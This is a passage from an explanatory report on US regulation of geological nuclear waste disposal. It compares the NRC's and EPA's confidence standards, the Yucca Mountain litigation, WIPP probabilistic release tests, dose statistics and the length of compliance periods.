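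EPA admitted that its wording should have been clearer, and said that it had meant only a general warning against extreme values. It also let the NRC keep reasonable assurance, as long as the NRC's approach included the four characteristics in EPA's definition.

In its comments on the NRC's draft, however, EPA had objected that extreme inputs would in effect tighten the dose limit, which by law was EPA's to set. The law told EPA to follow guidance from the National Academy of Sciences, which had recommended "cautious, but reasonable" assumptions. If extreme inputs inflated the calculated dose a thousandfold, a repository could meet a limit of 15 millirem only if its real dose were below 0.015 millirem. Another commenter told the NRC that most people in the field already thought reasonable assurance was stricter than reasonable expectation, and asked it to say so plainly if it considered the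 two equivalent.

The NRC replied that reasonable assurance did not force it to focus on extreme values, and that it had not meant to apply a stricter statistical test, such as comparing the limit with the 95th percentile of the estimated dose. It adopted EPA's term for the period after closure "to avoid any misunderstanding" and to be consistent with EPA's final standard. It kept reasonable assurance for the period before closure, as at other operating facilities.

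By its own account, the NRC gave up the phrase "reasonable assurance" but kept its method. Its draft had already based compliance on the expected annual dose, so the concession required little change. EPA had shown that DOE's calculations were very conservative, but not that the phrase was the cause. DOE's analysts had other reasons for caution, since a pessimistic number is easier to defend than a realistic one under any standard. DOE's 2008 licence application, filed seven years after the NRC changed its term, still relied on important conservative assumptions.

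## Is reasonable expectation a weaker standard than reasonable assurance?

Nevada thought reasonable expectation was weaker and tried to have the new phrase struck down. In 2002 the state, Clark County and the city of Las Vegas challenged the NRC's licensing rules for Yucca Mountain, arguing among other things that the NRC had adopted a "lax" standard of proof. The D.C. Circuit heard this claim together with other challenges to the repository in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004).

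### A claim the court did not have to decide

Nevada pointed out that the NRC required reasonable assurance elsewhere and that the Supreme Court had approved that standard in 1961. It argued that replacing this tested standard with a "vague" one was arbitrary and broke two federal laws.

In the 1961 case, a labour union challenged the construction permit for a reactor near Detroit, and the Supreme Court upheld the finding of reasonable assurance behind the permit. But the permit was provisional, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had to make another safety finding before the reactor could run. Part of the fuel melted in 1966, and the operators shut the reactor down, repaired it and started it again. Reasonable assurance had therefore been tested where people could check a judgment twice and recover if it was wrong, so that experience is of limited help in judging a sealed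 repository.

The NRC told the D.C. Circuit that there was "no consequential difference" between its new phrase, "reasonable expectation", and "reasonable assurance", and its lawyer confirmed at the hearing that the two were identical in substance. Nevada called this a welcome concession and accepted it, so the court did not decide the point.

So no court has ruled that the two standards are equivalent. Nevada did get a statement in the brief that it could quote at the licensing hearing if the NRC seemed to be asking too little of DOE. It is less clear how far that statement binds the NRC. The general counsel's name was on the brief, but Nevada might have to argue that a brief counts as the kind of formal written interpretation that binds the agency.

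The concession also fits poorly with what the agencies had said three years earlier. When the NRC adopted the phrase in 2001, it said reasonable expectation gave it the flexibility it needed to handle the greater uncertainty of long-term projections. The EPA, which Nevada was suing in the same case, had written that reasonable assurance carried a much higher burden of proof.

### What the older rule already conceded

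The wording of the NRC's older general rule, Part 60, supports what the agency's lawyers told the court. In section 60.101, from 1983, the NRC conceded that nobody could offer proof, "in the ordinary sense of the word", of how a repository will perform over hundreds or thousands of years. It still asked for reasonable assurance, "making allowance for the time period, hazards, and uncertainties involved". It expected applicants to rely on accelerated tests and predictive models, supported by field and laboratory work, monitoring data and studies of natural analogues (natural systems where a similar process has run for a very long time).

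EPA issued its reasonable expectation clause two years later and used the same words to say that proof is not available in the ordinary sense. Both agencies based the judgment on the record before the regulator. As written, the two clauses differ mainly in the name of the standard.

This weakens EPA's claim that the terms differ, at least as a claim about what the NRC's rules required of a repository. The NRC had already adjusted its term for the long-term projections that EPA thought it didn't suit. EPA could still be right that analysts trained on reactors may bring reactor methods to a repository out of habit, despite the allowances in section 60.101. Comparing the wording of the rules can't rule that out.

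Another part of the old rule better supports EPA's complaint. Section 60.122 lists conditions that could harm a site's performance, such as past earthquakes that would matter if they happened again. If a site had one of these conditions, DOE had to evaluate its effect using assumptions "not likely to underestimate" it. DOE could overestimate the harm without breaking this requirement, which explicitly favoured pessimistic assumptions. The NRC left such siting criteria out of the Yucca Mountain rule. But the requirement was separate from the standard, and the NRC could have removed it without changing the standard's name.

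The wording also changed from "may" to "must". Section 60.101 allows a demonstration of compliance to take uncertainties and gaps in knowledge into account, while section 63.101, the Yucca Mountain counterpart reproduced in FindLaw's *Purpose and nature of findings*, requires it. If anything, this makes the newer rule stricter, since DOE cannot present a single confident number and leave out the uncertainty.

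### The tests for individual barriers

Another change made more difference to what DOE had to show. Under Part 60, the whole repository had to meet EPA's limits, and individual parts of it also had to meet numerical tests that the NRC set in section 60.113.

The waste packages had to contain the waste almost completely for 300 to 1,000 years after closure, with the Commission choosing the exact period. This period covers the time when the waste is hottest and most radioactive. A package that took 100,000 years to corrode through would easily meet this requirement.

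After that period, the engineered barriers as a whole could release no more than one part in 100,000 per year of the amount of each radionuclide that remained 1,000 years after closure. If 1,000 grams of a radionuclide remained at that point, no more than 0.01 gram could escape in a year, or 90 grams (9 per cent) over the next 9,000 years. The NRC exempted radionuclides released in very small amounts.

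The rock had to meet a separate requirement. Before any waste arrived, groundwater had to take at least 1,000 years to travel from the disturbed rock around the tunnels to the environment outside the site, along the fastest path that radionuclides were likely to take. A site could fail because a few fractures carried water quickly, even if most of its water moved slowly.

This test was awkward for Yucca Mountain, where investigators had found chlorine-36 in the exploratory tunnel, a sign that water had flowed quickly down to the level of the repository. The finding does not show that the site would have failed, because the test measured the water's travel onward from the repository. But it made fast paths in the rock harder to dismiss.

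The Commission could relax the tests in a particular case, accepting a shorter travel time, a different containment period or a higher release rate, as long as the repository still met the overall standard under expected conditions. DOE would have had to ask for the exception and defend it on the record.

The Yucca Mountain rule sets no minimum performance for individual barriers. DOE must identify the important natural and engineered barriers and describe, with technical support, what each can do, but the limits apply to the whole system.

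### The objection and the court's answer

Several commenters on the draft told the NRC that dropping the tests weakened the safety requirements. Nevada made the same complaint in court. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act requires "a system of multiple barriers", and Nevada argued that this meant little if no barrier had to provide protection substantially independent of the others. It also accused the NRC of abandoning defence in depth, the principle that a system should survive the unexpected failure of one of its parts. Finally, Nevada argued that the law required the rock to be the main barrier.

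The D.C. Circuit rejected all of these arguments. It found that Congress had required multiple barriers without saying how much each must contribute, so it had left that to the NRC. The law told DOE to put geology first when choosing a site, but the NRC did not have to apply the same priority when licensing one.

The judges also accepted the NRC's explanation for changing its approach. The NRC said that more than 15 years of progress in performance assessment had made it much more confident in calculations for a whole repository. The barrier tests were written when those methods were new and had never had broad support among specialists, and both the National Academy of Sciences and the NRC's own advisory committee had criticised them. Applying them might cost the waste programme a lot of money without making anyone safer. The NRC had also meant the tests to be separate, independent and easy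 to carry out, but experience had shown they were none of these.

That last reason is the most persuasive. To estimate the fastest travel time through fractured rock, DOE would need much of the same uncertain groundwater model that it uses to calculate the dose. Passing the travel-time test would therefore add less confidence than it seemed to.

But the tests did not have to be fully independent to be useful. If DOE's corrosion model is wrong, its estimate of groundwater travel time may still be right. If a calculation shows that no package fails for 10,000 years, the calculated dose over that period is zero whether the rock is good or bad, so the result does not show whether the rock would protect anyone if the packages failed early. Part 60 would still have required the rock to meet a minimum standard. Under the newer rule, DOE has to describe what the rock can do, and the commissioners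 have to decide whether that is enough.

The court asked whether the law allowed the new approach and whether the NRC had explained it. It did not find that the approach was safer. On the first question, it deferred to the NRC's reading of an unclear statute, under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. The Supreme Court said that this did not undo earlier rulings, so the decision on Yucca Mountain stands. But a court reviewing a similar rule for a new site would have to interpret the law for itself.

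The NRC had already left the barrier tests out of its February 1999 draft, which still required reasonable assurance, so the change to reasonable expectation did not cause their loss. The NRC could also have kept the tests alongside the new phrase.

### How the NRC staff used the standard

DOE submitted its application of more than 8,000 pages in June 2008. The Obama administration then decided to abandon the site, and in 2010 DOE asked to withdraw the application. An NRC licensing board refused, and the commissioners split evenly on whether to overrule it. In September 2011, with money running out, the board suspended the hearing. Two years later the D.C. Circuit ordered the NRC to resume work with the funds it had left, and the commissioners spent them mainly on finishing the staff's safety evaluation.

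The staff published the volume on safety after closure in October 2014. They found "with reasonable expectation" that DOE had demonstrated compliance with the rules for that period, subject to conditions they proposed for a construction authorisation. The finding covered the requirement for multiple barriers, the limits on individual dose and groundwater contamination, and the separate analysis of human intrusion.

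This is the fullest use that anyone at the NRC has made of reasonable expectation, but it does little to show whether the standard is weaker than reasonable assurance. DOE's average calculated dose peaked at about 0.24 millirem a year in the first 10,000 years, against a limit of 15, and at about 2 millirem a year over a million years, against a limit of 100. The true averages could be 50 times what DOE calculated and still comply, so the staff might well have reached the same result under reasonable assurance.

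The finding also did not amount to approval. In January 2015, in the last volume of the evaluation, the staff advised against authorising construction for the time being, because DOE had not secured the land and water rights it needed and the environmental review was incomplete. The staff finished the missing part of the environmental review in 2016.

More importantly, the staff do not decide the case. The opponents, mainly Nevada, had about 300 objections waiting for the hearing, many of them about safety after closure. A reasonable expectation is defined as resting on the full record before the NRC, and a hearing would have added Nevada's witnesses and the cross-examination of DOE's. The staff's finding is a well-informed opinion on a record that the opponents have not yet been able to contest in full.

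The Commission itself has never made a final finding either way, and there is no sign that it will soon. *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (Larson, 2026), a Congressional Research Service brief, reported in November that political and legal opposition had delayed the repository's licensing, construction and operation. Yucca Mountain has had no development money for more than 15 years, according to *The U.S. Has $50 Billion for Nuclear Waste and Nowhere to Put It* (Zaremba, 2026). Meanwhile, DOE has signed memoranda of understanding with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho on campuses that could reprocess spent fuel and dispose of waste (Larson, 2026). *Dems look to repeal Yucca Mountain as Trump admin shifts nuclear hopes* (Boger, 2026) reported in October that Nevada Democrats had reintroduced a bill to end the site's status as the country's only designated repository.

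EPA has made final decisions about WIPP under the reasonable expectation standard. But it has always used that standard for disposal there, so we can't use WIPP to make a before-and-after comparison with reasonable assurance.

### The same, more realistic, or laxer?

There is fairly strong evidence that the two standards require the same degree of confidence. The NRC said so in court, Nevada accepted it, and the 1983 and 1985 clauses are nearly identical. The main evidence against this view is EPA's remark about a higher burden of proof, which EPA contradicted elsewhere in the same set of responses.

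It is also fair to call reasonable expectation more realistic, but this describes how analysts should do the calculation more than how sure the regulator must be. EPA's definition includes warnings about omitted processes and extreme values, and Section 60.101 has no equivalent. The practical effect seems to have been modest, since DOE still used important conservative assumptions in 2008 and the staff accepted an application that contained them.

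The argument that "reasonable expectation" is a weaker standard than "reasonable assurance" has some merit, but less than Nevada first suggested. Neither phrase sets a numerical threshold, so commissioners who wanted to approve a doubtful repository could use either to justify it, though they might find an "expectation" easier to defend than an "assurance". The NRC's decision not to apply the barrier tests to Yucca Mountain is better evidence that it relaxed its requirements, because DOE would otherwise have had to pass those tests or ask the Commission to vary them.

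A close case would be a better test of the phrase. Suppose DOE had calculated an average dose of 14 millirem a year, just under the limit, but a sizeable minority of its runs had come out well above the limit. The commissioners would then have had to say whether they expected the repository to comply and whether they were assured that it would.

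## How is compliance judged from a probability distribution?

A performance assessment gives hundreds of results for the same repository. Most can be far below a limit while a few are far above it, so regulators need a rule for deciding whether the repository complies. At WIPP, the EPA limits the probability of a large release, while at Yucca Mountain, the NRC would compare an average dose with a fixed limit.

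### Chance and ignorance

The calculated releases from WIPP all begin with someone accidentally drilling into the waste. The repository lies in the Delaware Basin, where companies drill for oil and gas. A drill could bring up pieces of solid waste, or pressurised brine could carry dissolved radionuclides up the hole to the surface or into a water-bearing layer above the repository.

Nobody can know when or where people will drill, so DOE treats drilling as random. It assumes that the average rate of the past century will continue for 10,000 years. When reviewing a plan to add two waste panels (groups of disposal rooms), EPA (2025) used a rate of 153 deep boreholes per square kilometre per 10,000 years, more than three times the rate in DOE's first application. The main disposal area would cover about 0.135 square kilometres, so this rate implies about 21 boreholes into it over 10,000 years.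 It is uncertain when these boreholes would be drilled, which containers they would strike and whether they would reach pressurised brine underneath.

As at Yucca Mountain, DOE also has to deal with fixed values that people know imperfectly, such as how much plutonium dissolves in brine. EPA's *CARD 34 Results of Performance Assessments* (1998), part of its review of DOE's first application, calls this kind of uncertainty "subjective" and the first kind "stochastic."

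DOE handled the two kinds in separate stages. The computer first drew a value for each of 57 poorly known quantities, which together described one possible version of the repository. For that version, it simulated 10,000 futures, each with a random sequence of boreholes, and added up the releases in each. If the total exceeded a certain amount in 600 of the 10,000 futures, the probability of exceeding that amount was 6 per cent. Plotting this probability for every amount gives an exceedance curve, which starts high for small releases and falls towards zero for large ones. The computer then drew 57 new values and repeated the process.

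Each curve shows the effect of chance on one version of the repository, while the spread between curves shows the effect of ignorance. Averaging the curves can hide this difference. For example, the average chance of exceeding the limit is 5 per cent if all 100 curves give a 5 per cent chance, but also if 5 curves give a 100 per cent chance and the other 95 give zero. In the first case, the outcome depends on future drillers. In the second, the repository's properties already determine whether it will exceed the limit, and research before closure might show whether it will. A regulator who saw only the average would not know to ask for that research.

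### The release test at WIPP

Under section 191.13(a) of EPA's general standard, DOE must show a reasonable expectation that total releases over 10,000 years will have:

- less than one chance in 10 of exceeding a release limit, and
- less than one chance in 1,000 of exceeding ten times that limit.

The rule therefore fixes the probabilities, but EPA still has to judge whether the calculation behind them is believable.

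The release limit grows with the amount of waste. For plutonium and americium, which matter most at WIPP, it is 100 curies (a unit of radioactivity) for every million curies of long-lived waste of this type, or one part in 10,000. DOE's first application assumed an inventory of 3.44 million curies, so the limit for each of these radionuclides was 344 curies. If several radionuclides escape, the analyst divides each release Q by its own limit L and adds the results:

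R = Q₁/L₁ + Q₂/L₂ + …

A future that released 172 curies of one plutonium isotope and 86 curies of an americium isotope would have R = 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, or three quarters of the limit.

The test allows a large release if it is unlikely enough. A repository with one chance in 20 of releasing five times the limit, and no chance of releasing more, would pass.

### How many curves are enough?

If DOE drew too few sets of values, it could miss a rare but very bad combination. EPA's criteria for WIPP therefore set a minimum in section 194.34, which the Department of Energy's *Compliance Recertification Application 2014 for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014) reproduces. DOE must generate enough curves that, at R = 1 and at R = 10, the highest one has at least a 95 per cent probability of exceeding the 99th percentile of all the curves the method could produce.

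A single random curve has a probability of 0.99 of falling below the 99th percentile. If DOE draws n curves independently, the probability that they all fall below it is 0.99ⁿ, so the probability that at least one exceeds it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The rule therefore requires:

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

Since n must be a whole number, DOE needed 299 curves. DOE and EPA both gave 298, which falls short of the required probability by less than 0.01 percentage points. The error made no difference because DOE ran 300 curves, in three batches of 100.

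DOE's draws were not fully independent, although the formula assumes they are. In each batch, DOE divided the range of every uncertain quantity into 100 bands of equal probability and took one value from each band. This method, Latin hypercube sampling, covers the extremes more reliably than random draws. EPA also checked the sample size by fitting a standard statistical distribution to the curves. At a tenth of the release limit, it estimated the 99th percentile at a probability of about 0.55, below the 0.61 of DOE's highest curve.

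DOE also has to display every curve, so readers can see the worst ones, but compliance depends on the mean of all the curves. DOE has to show with 95 per cent statistical confidence that this mean meets both parts of the release test.

### What the WIPP curves showed

All 300 curves in DOE's first application complied. At the release limit, only two gave a probability above 1 in 10,000, the smallest nonzero probability that a set of 10,000 futures can produce. But EPA questioned 58 of the inputs, remained concerned about 24 after DOE replied, and required DOE to calculate another 300 curves with values that EPA chose. EPA based its 1998 certification on this second set.

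The margin differs greatly depending on whether it is measured by release size or by probability. On the second set's mean curve, there was a one-in-ten chance of releasing more than 0.124 times the limit, so the repository would still have passed that part of the test if every release had been eight times larger. The probability of exceeding the limit itself was below 1 in 10,000, at least 1,000 times lower than the rule allows. Both figures are correct, and they differ so much because the curve falls very steeply. The factor of eight is more useful to someone who suspects that the model underestimates every release.

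Later calculations also passed. The figures below are releases, expressed as multiples of the limit. Each has either a 1-in-10 or a 1-in-1,000 chance of being exceeded, according to the mean curve.

| Calculation | 1-in-10 chance (must be below 1) | 1-in-1,000 chance (must be below 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun that EPA required before the 1998 certification | 0.124 | 0.382 |
| DOE's recalculation for its 2009 application | 0.090 | 1.100 |
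| DOE's 2014 application | 0.037 | 0.261 |
| DOE's 2025 study of the two added panels | 0.061 | 0.544 |
| EPA's 2025 rerun of that study with its own inputs | 0.259 | 1.967 |

In the recalculation for 2009, one of the 300 curves exceeded the limit at the 1-in-10 level. The Department of Energy attributed this to a mismatch between two parts of the model, which overestimated how much contaminated brine could escape. EPA examined the curve and found that it did not affect compliance, because EPA judges compliance by the mean curve. At the 1-in-1,000 level, however, a few high curves raised the mean release to 1.10, above the 90th percentile of 1.00.

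The 2025 results show how little the required statistical confidence covers. DOE calculated a mean of 0.061, with 95 per cent confidence limits of 0.056 and 0.068. EPA then changed some of the inputs and got 0.259, about four times DOE's mean and far outside those limits. DOE had calculated the limits by comparing its three batches, so they show how much the mean might change if DOE drew new random values from the same ranges and used the same model, but not whether the ranges or the model are right.

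EPA changed the inputs for several reasons. DOE had used an older drilling rate of 99 boreholes per square kilometre, from a method that counted every well of unknown depth as shallow. Correcting inconsistencies in DOE's chemical database raised the calculated solubility of one form of americium and plutonium about thirteenfold in one of the brines. DOE had also treated two chemical forms of plutonium as equally likely, but EPA thought the more soluble one was highly likely to control how much plutonium dissolved.

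EPA still found a reasonable expectation of compliance and approved the new panels, because its own mean and the upper confidence limit stayed below the release limits. If DOE's first figure had been 0.3 instead of 0.061, the same fourfold increase would have put it over the limit.

### The average dose at Yucca Mountain

At Yucca Mountain, the annual dose limits are 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem after that. EPA estimated that 100 millirem a year carries an annual cancer risk of 5.75 in 100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service. Critics described this as a lifetime risk of 4 in 1,000, which is the same estimate added up over 70 years.

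The NRC has to compare these limits with the arithmetic mean of the calculated doses, so the peak of DOE's mean curve in each period must stay below that period's limit. EPA once planned to use the median, the dose that half the runs exceed, for the period after 10,000 years. It proposed this in 2005, with a limit of 350 millirem a year, after a court rejected its original 10,000-year cut-off. EPA believed that the median better represented the centre of the likely results. Some critics argued that using the median would make the standard easier for DOE to meet, and Nevada officials called the whole proposed standard "unlawful and arbitrary".

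An invented example shows how much the statistic can matter. Suppose the calculated doses at some time follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. The median is 1 millirem a year and the geometric standard deviation is 10, so about two thirds of the results lie between 0.1 and 10 millirem. Then:

mean = 1 × exp[(ln 10)²/2] ≈ 14 millirem

95th percentile = 1 × 10^1.645 ≈ 44 millirem

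Against a limit of 15 millirem, this repository passes easily on the median and narrowly on the mean, but fails badly on the 95th percentile. About 12 per cent of the results exceed the limit. If the geometric standard deviation rose from 10 to 10.3, the mean would also exceed the limit, although the median would still be 1 millirem.

EPA had a reasonable case for using the median. In this example, the highest 1 per cent of results contribute about half of the mean, so in a set of 300 runs the mean depends heavily on about three of them. With purely random sampling, the standard error of the mean would be about 12 millirem, nearly as large as the mean. The median is much more stable, but only because it ignores the size of the doses above it, which could all be a thousand times larger without changing it.

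Combining the higher limit with the median would have made the standard much more lenient. If the results were as spread out as in the example, a median of 350 millirem would correspond to a mean of nearly 5,000, or 50 times the limit that EPA eventually chose. With a geometric standard deviation of 3, the mean would be about 640.

EPA's final 2008 rule lowered the limit to 100 millirem and returned to the mean for both periods. Commenters had pointed out that the National Academy of Sciences, whose advice EPA had to follow, recommended using mean values. EPA added that the mean was a straightforward test and matched its practice at WIPP. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009) then added the new limit and the mean to the licensing rules.

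DOE's licence application would have met the dose limits using the median, the mean or the 95th percentile. The mean dose peaked at about 0.24 millirem a year in the earlier period and 2 millirem in the later one. Doses cannot be negative, so if the mean at some time is 2 millirem, at most 2 per cent of the results at that time can exceed 100, however skewed they are. By the same reasoning, the 95th percentile can be no higher than 4.8 millirem in the earlier period and 40 in the later one. This conclusion holds only if the model is sound, and DOE cautioned that its estimates could change if opponents successfully challenged its assumptions during licensing.

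### How uncertainty about timing can lower the mean

The mean dose can also be lower because analysts know less. Suppose a repository is certain to give people 30 millirem a year during one of the ten 1,000-year blocks in the first 10,000 years, and each block is equally likely. In any given year, there is a one-in-ten chance that the dose is 30 millirem, and otherwise it is zero. The mean is therefore 3 millirem every year, a fifth of the 15-millirem limit, even though people in one of the blocks are certain to receive twice the limit.

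Analysts call this effect risk dilution. If the same dose could occur at any time within 100,000 years, the mean would drop to 0.3 millirem. Better research on the timing could then make a compliant repository fail the standard, even though the repository had not changed. An applicant who benefits from the uncertainty therefore has little reason to do that research.

The median makes the problem worse, since in this example it is zero throughout. The 95th percentile at each moment is 30 millirem, which does reveal the dose. Another remedy is to take the highest dose in each future, whenever it occurs, and then average those peaks. This gives 30 millirem, whereas averaging across futures at each moment and then taking the highest average gives 3 millirem.

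The best defence of the mean is that it measures the risk to each person. The academy recommended that EPA limit individual risk, and regulators assume that risk is proportional to dose. On that assumption, someone living in a randomly chosen block, with one chance in ten of receiving 30 millirem a year, faces the same risk as someone certain to receive 3 millirem. This defence is reasonable if the standard is meant to limit each person's risk as judged today, but weaker if it is meant to guarantee every generation a dose below 15 millirem, because the regulator already knows that some people will receive more.

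EPA did not address timing when it explained its return to the mean in 2008. Some US rules nevertheless limit dilution, whether or not that was intended. The WIPP test adds up releases over 10,000 years, so a release counts in full whether it comes in year 500 or year 9,500. The separate drilling analysis at Yucca Mountain assumes that drilling occurs, so the small chance of drilling in any particular year does not reduce the result. The main dose calculation there, however, averages over the possible dates of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions. To see how much this lowers the result, the NRC would need to look at the doses in individual futures as well as the mean.

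### What no distribution covers

Random sampling cannot correct an error that every run shares, as with the model in which all water moves fast. Other errors are ordinary mistakes. In the calculations for its 2004 WIPP application, DOE used the wrong input files for two of its three batches, so some values were repeated when new ones should have been drawn. It also left out part of one release calculation. EPA and DOE found these errors in review, and EPA required a new calculation. After the corrections and some other changes, the mean release at the 1-in-1,000 level rose from 0.507 to 0.601 times the limit, which was above the original calculation's upper confidence limit of 0.552.

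An omitted scenario is harder to find. EPA's 2005 proposal for Yucca Mountain would have let DOE limit its analysis of earthquakes after 10,000 years to damage to the tunnels and waste packages. The academy had pointed out that an earthquake could also raise the water table, and EPA added this effect to the final rule. The effect is probably minor, because a 1992 scientific review concluded that the water table would rise no more than a few tens of metres, and the repository would be about 300 metres above it. But DOE could not have learned whether the effect mattered from a model that left it out, however many times it ran the model.

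The rules also allow assessments to leave out very unlikely events. For Yucca Mountain, the cut-off is one chance in 100 million per year. EPA guidance on the general standard that applies to WIPP, reproduced by CustomsMobile, has an equivalent cut-off. Leaving out one event below the cut-off usually has little effect on the mean dose. If such an event gave people 100,000 millirem a year for 1,000 years, the chance at any time that it had happened within the previous 1,000 years would be at most 1 in 100,000, so it would add at most about 1 millirem a year to the mean.

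This reasoning works only if the estimated probability is roughly right. EPA noted that investigators' estimates of the annual chance of volcanic disruption at the repository ranged from 5.4 in 10 billion to 1 in a million. The lowest estimate implies about a 0.05 per cent chance of at least one such event in a million years, and the highest implies a 63 per cent chance. DOE included volcanoes, but an analyst who trusted the lowest estimate could have left them out because it is below the cut-off.

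Analysts can allow for some doubt about a model by giving weight to an alternative, as DOE did when it gave equal odds to two chemical forms of plutonium. EPA disagreed with those odds, but it could see and change them. Nobody can assign odds to a process that no one has thought of, so the calculated probability of exceeding a limit is reliable only if the list of possibilities is nearly complete.

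## What does a dose calculated for the far future tell us?

DOE calculated that the average dose from Yucca Mountain to someone using well water south of the mountain would peak at about 2 millirem a year within a million years. Nobody knows whether anyone will live there then, or where they will get their water. The international bodies that advise on disposal agree that such a figure should not be read as a forecast of the dose somebody will receive. It is easy to misread that way because regulators also use millirem to measure the exposure of living people.

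### An indicator of protection

Weiss, Larsson and colleagues (2013) set out the ICRP's position in Publication 122, *Radiological Protection in Geological Disposal of Long-lived Solid Radioactive Waste*. They recommend against treating dose estimates as direct measures of health effects more than several hundred years ahead. Beyond that, the estimates are "indicators of the protection afforded by the geological disposal facility" and are mainly used to compare options.

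The IAEA similarly calls estimates of possible doses "indicators of the protection of people" in its safety requirements for disposal. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency wrote in 2007 that such calculations are "illustrations of possible system behaviour rather than predictions of outcomes", a passage EPA quoted a year later.

A dose estimate depends on how much radioactivity escapes, how much of it people take in, and how much harm it does them. *Radiation Protection Recommendations as Applied to the Disposal of Long-lived Solid Radioactive Waste*, an earlier ICRP report known as Publication 81, attributes the growing uncertainty over time to incomplete knowledge of the repository, the rock, the surface environment and human habits. Physics and geology can help predict how much radioactivity will escape, but not what people's habits will be.

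They do not help us predict harm either. As EPA pointed out, the cancer risk from a given dose depends on how common cancer already is, which changes with diet, medicine and other factors. If doctors in the year 4000 can cure most cancers, a dose of 100 millirem will do less harm than it does now.

### The person at the well

Anyone calculating a dose has to decide who receives it. EPA's rule for Yucca Mountain requires DOE to vary the geology, hydrology and climate over time, but to hold society, human biology, knowledge and technology constant. The calculation therefore allows the climate to change over thousands of years but assumes that the people of Amargosa Valley, the nearest farming community, will live as they do today.

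EPA followed a National Academy of Sciences panel's advice to assume present conditions. The panel thought people could extrapolate human activity with reasonable confidence for decades or, at most, a few hundred years. Any detailed picture of the valley in the year 50,000 would be invented, so an applicant could choose one that favored its application.

The dose is calculated for the "reasonably maximally exposed individual", who drinks two litres of well water a day. The NRC also had to settle how much water would dilute the contamination. It first proposed that DOE work out the water demand of a community of up to 100 people on 15 to 25 farms, roughly the number of farms needed to grow the local food that people in the area eat. In the final rule, it replaced this with a fixed 3,000 acre-feet a year (about 3.7 billion litres), partly to limit speculation.

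The effect of that choice is easiest to see for drinking water alone:

dose = (M / V) × W × k

Here M is the radioactivity that reaches the wells in a year, V is the 3.7 billion litres that dilute it, W is the 730 litres the person drinks, and k is the dose per unit of radioactivity swallowed. Only M describes how well the repository works. If the wells capture the whole release, the person drinks about one five-millionth of it. If the NRC had chosen a tenth of that volume, 300 acre-feet, the same leak would have given ten times the dose. The full calculation also includes food grown with the water.

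The person's location is a convention too. EPA placed the person about 18 kilometres away because the water table is deeper nearer the mountain, and pumping irrigation water from more than 300 feet (about 90 metres) down cost more than the water was worth. Someone living closer might drink more contaminated water but would not eat crops grown with it, so EPA expected their total dose to be lower. Nevada argued that people could farm much closer. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in 2004 because the record supported EPA's view of present-day costs. Cheaper pumps or energy could lower those costs within decades.

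The panel also assumed that future societies would not have eliminated the cancer risk from radiation. A French safety rule of 1991 was more explicit, telling analysts to assume no scientific progress, particularly in medicine.

These conventions err in different directions. The assumption about medicine probably exaggerates the harm, as does the rule that the person always lives above the most contaminated water. But the assumption that nobody farms closer to the mountain may understate the dose, so it would be wrong to treat the result as a safe upper bound on what anyone could receive.

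### The prescribed borehole

The dose calculated for drilling into the waste depends even more on convention, because people choose whether and how to drill. ICRP Publication 81 treats the consequences for a deliberate intruder as mainly the intruder's own responsibility, which narrows the problem to people who drill into the waste by accident after everyone has forgotten the repository.

Weiss and colleagues do not apply the ICRP's usual design criterion, 0.3 millisievert (30 millirem) a year, to accidental drilling. They ask designers to make it less likely instead. The IAEA uses a sliding scale based on the yearly dose to people living around the site:

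- Below 1 millisievert, no special effort is warranted.
- Between 1 and 20, designers should make reasonable efforts to reduce the chance of intrusion or limit its effects.
- Above 20, they should consider another way to dispose of the waste.

US rules apply a dose limit to accidental drilling at Yucca Mountain, but only for a single borehole that the rules describe. The NRC told DOE to assume that no solid particles of waste fall down the hole, and to count only the radionuclides that water carries to the water table. The calculation therefore covers the person at the well but not the drilling crew, who the IAEA says could receive high doses. At WIPP, by contrast, waste that a drill brings to the surface counts towards the release limit.

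The Yucca Mountain calculation is still useful because it tests whether the rest of the system can protect the well after a drill has pierced one waste package and the rock beneath it. It does not estimate what drillers will do or what would happen to them.

### 10,000 years or a million?

If human habits are unpredictable after a few centuries, it is hard to know when a dose calculation should stop. The academy's panel addressed this in its 1995 report, *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards*, by treating geology and human behavior separately. It judged that analysts could assess most physical and geological aspects of the repository for as long as the geology remained basically stable, or about a million years, and it accepted assumptions about how people would live.

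The panel found "no scientific basis" for stopping at 10,000 years. The highest risk might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after disposal, so the panel recommended testing compliance at the time of highest risk, as long as that time fell within the stable period. It repeated an earlier study's criticism that a 10,000-year limit "makes compliance rather easy". Packages that last 10,000 years would pass such a test even if the waste then escaped quickly. Much of the hazard would still remain after 10,000 years. Neptunium-237, one of the radionuclides DOE expected to bury, has a half-life of over two million years, so more than 99.6 per cent of it would be left.

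EPA nevertheless chose 10,000 years in 2001, and the NRC adopted the same period. EPA already used that period for other long-lived hazardous waste and in its general repository standard, and many other countries used it too. EPA thought a shorter period would focus attention on things designers can control, such as the waste packages. It also argued that although models could produce numbers for a million years, those numbers were not reliable enough for a regulatory decision. DOE agreed, calling a much longer period "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable".

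DOE still had to calculate the later peak dose and publish it in its environmental impact statement. But no limit applied to that dose, and the NRC barred opponents from litigating it at the licensing hearing.

EPA's point about the reliability of models is serious, because a small error in a corrosion rate could change the predicted date of a package's failure by many thousands of years. Its other argument, that nobody can predict human behaviour over such periods, is much weaker. That uncertainty is already overwhelming after 1,000 years, so it counts against EPA's own 10,000-year period nearly as much as against a million-year one. If regulators can use an imaginary person to represent the people of the year 9000, they can do the same for the year 900,000.

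In 2004 the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year period in both agencies' rules without having to decide who was right about the science. A 1992 law required EPA's standards to be "based upon and consistent with" the academy's findings, and the court found that EPA had "unabashedly rejected" them. It told EPA to write a consistent standard or ask Congress for permission to depart from the academy's advice.

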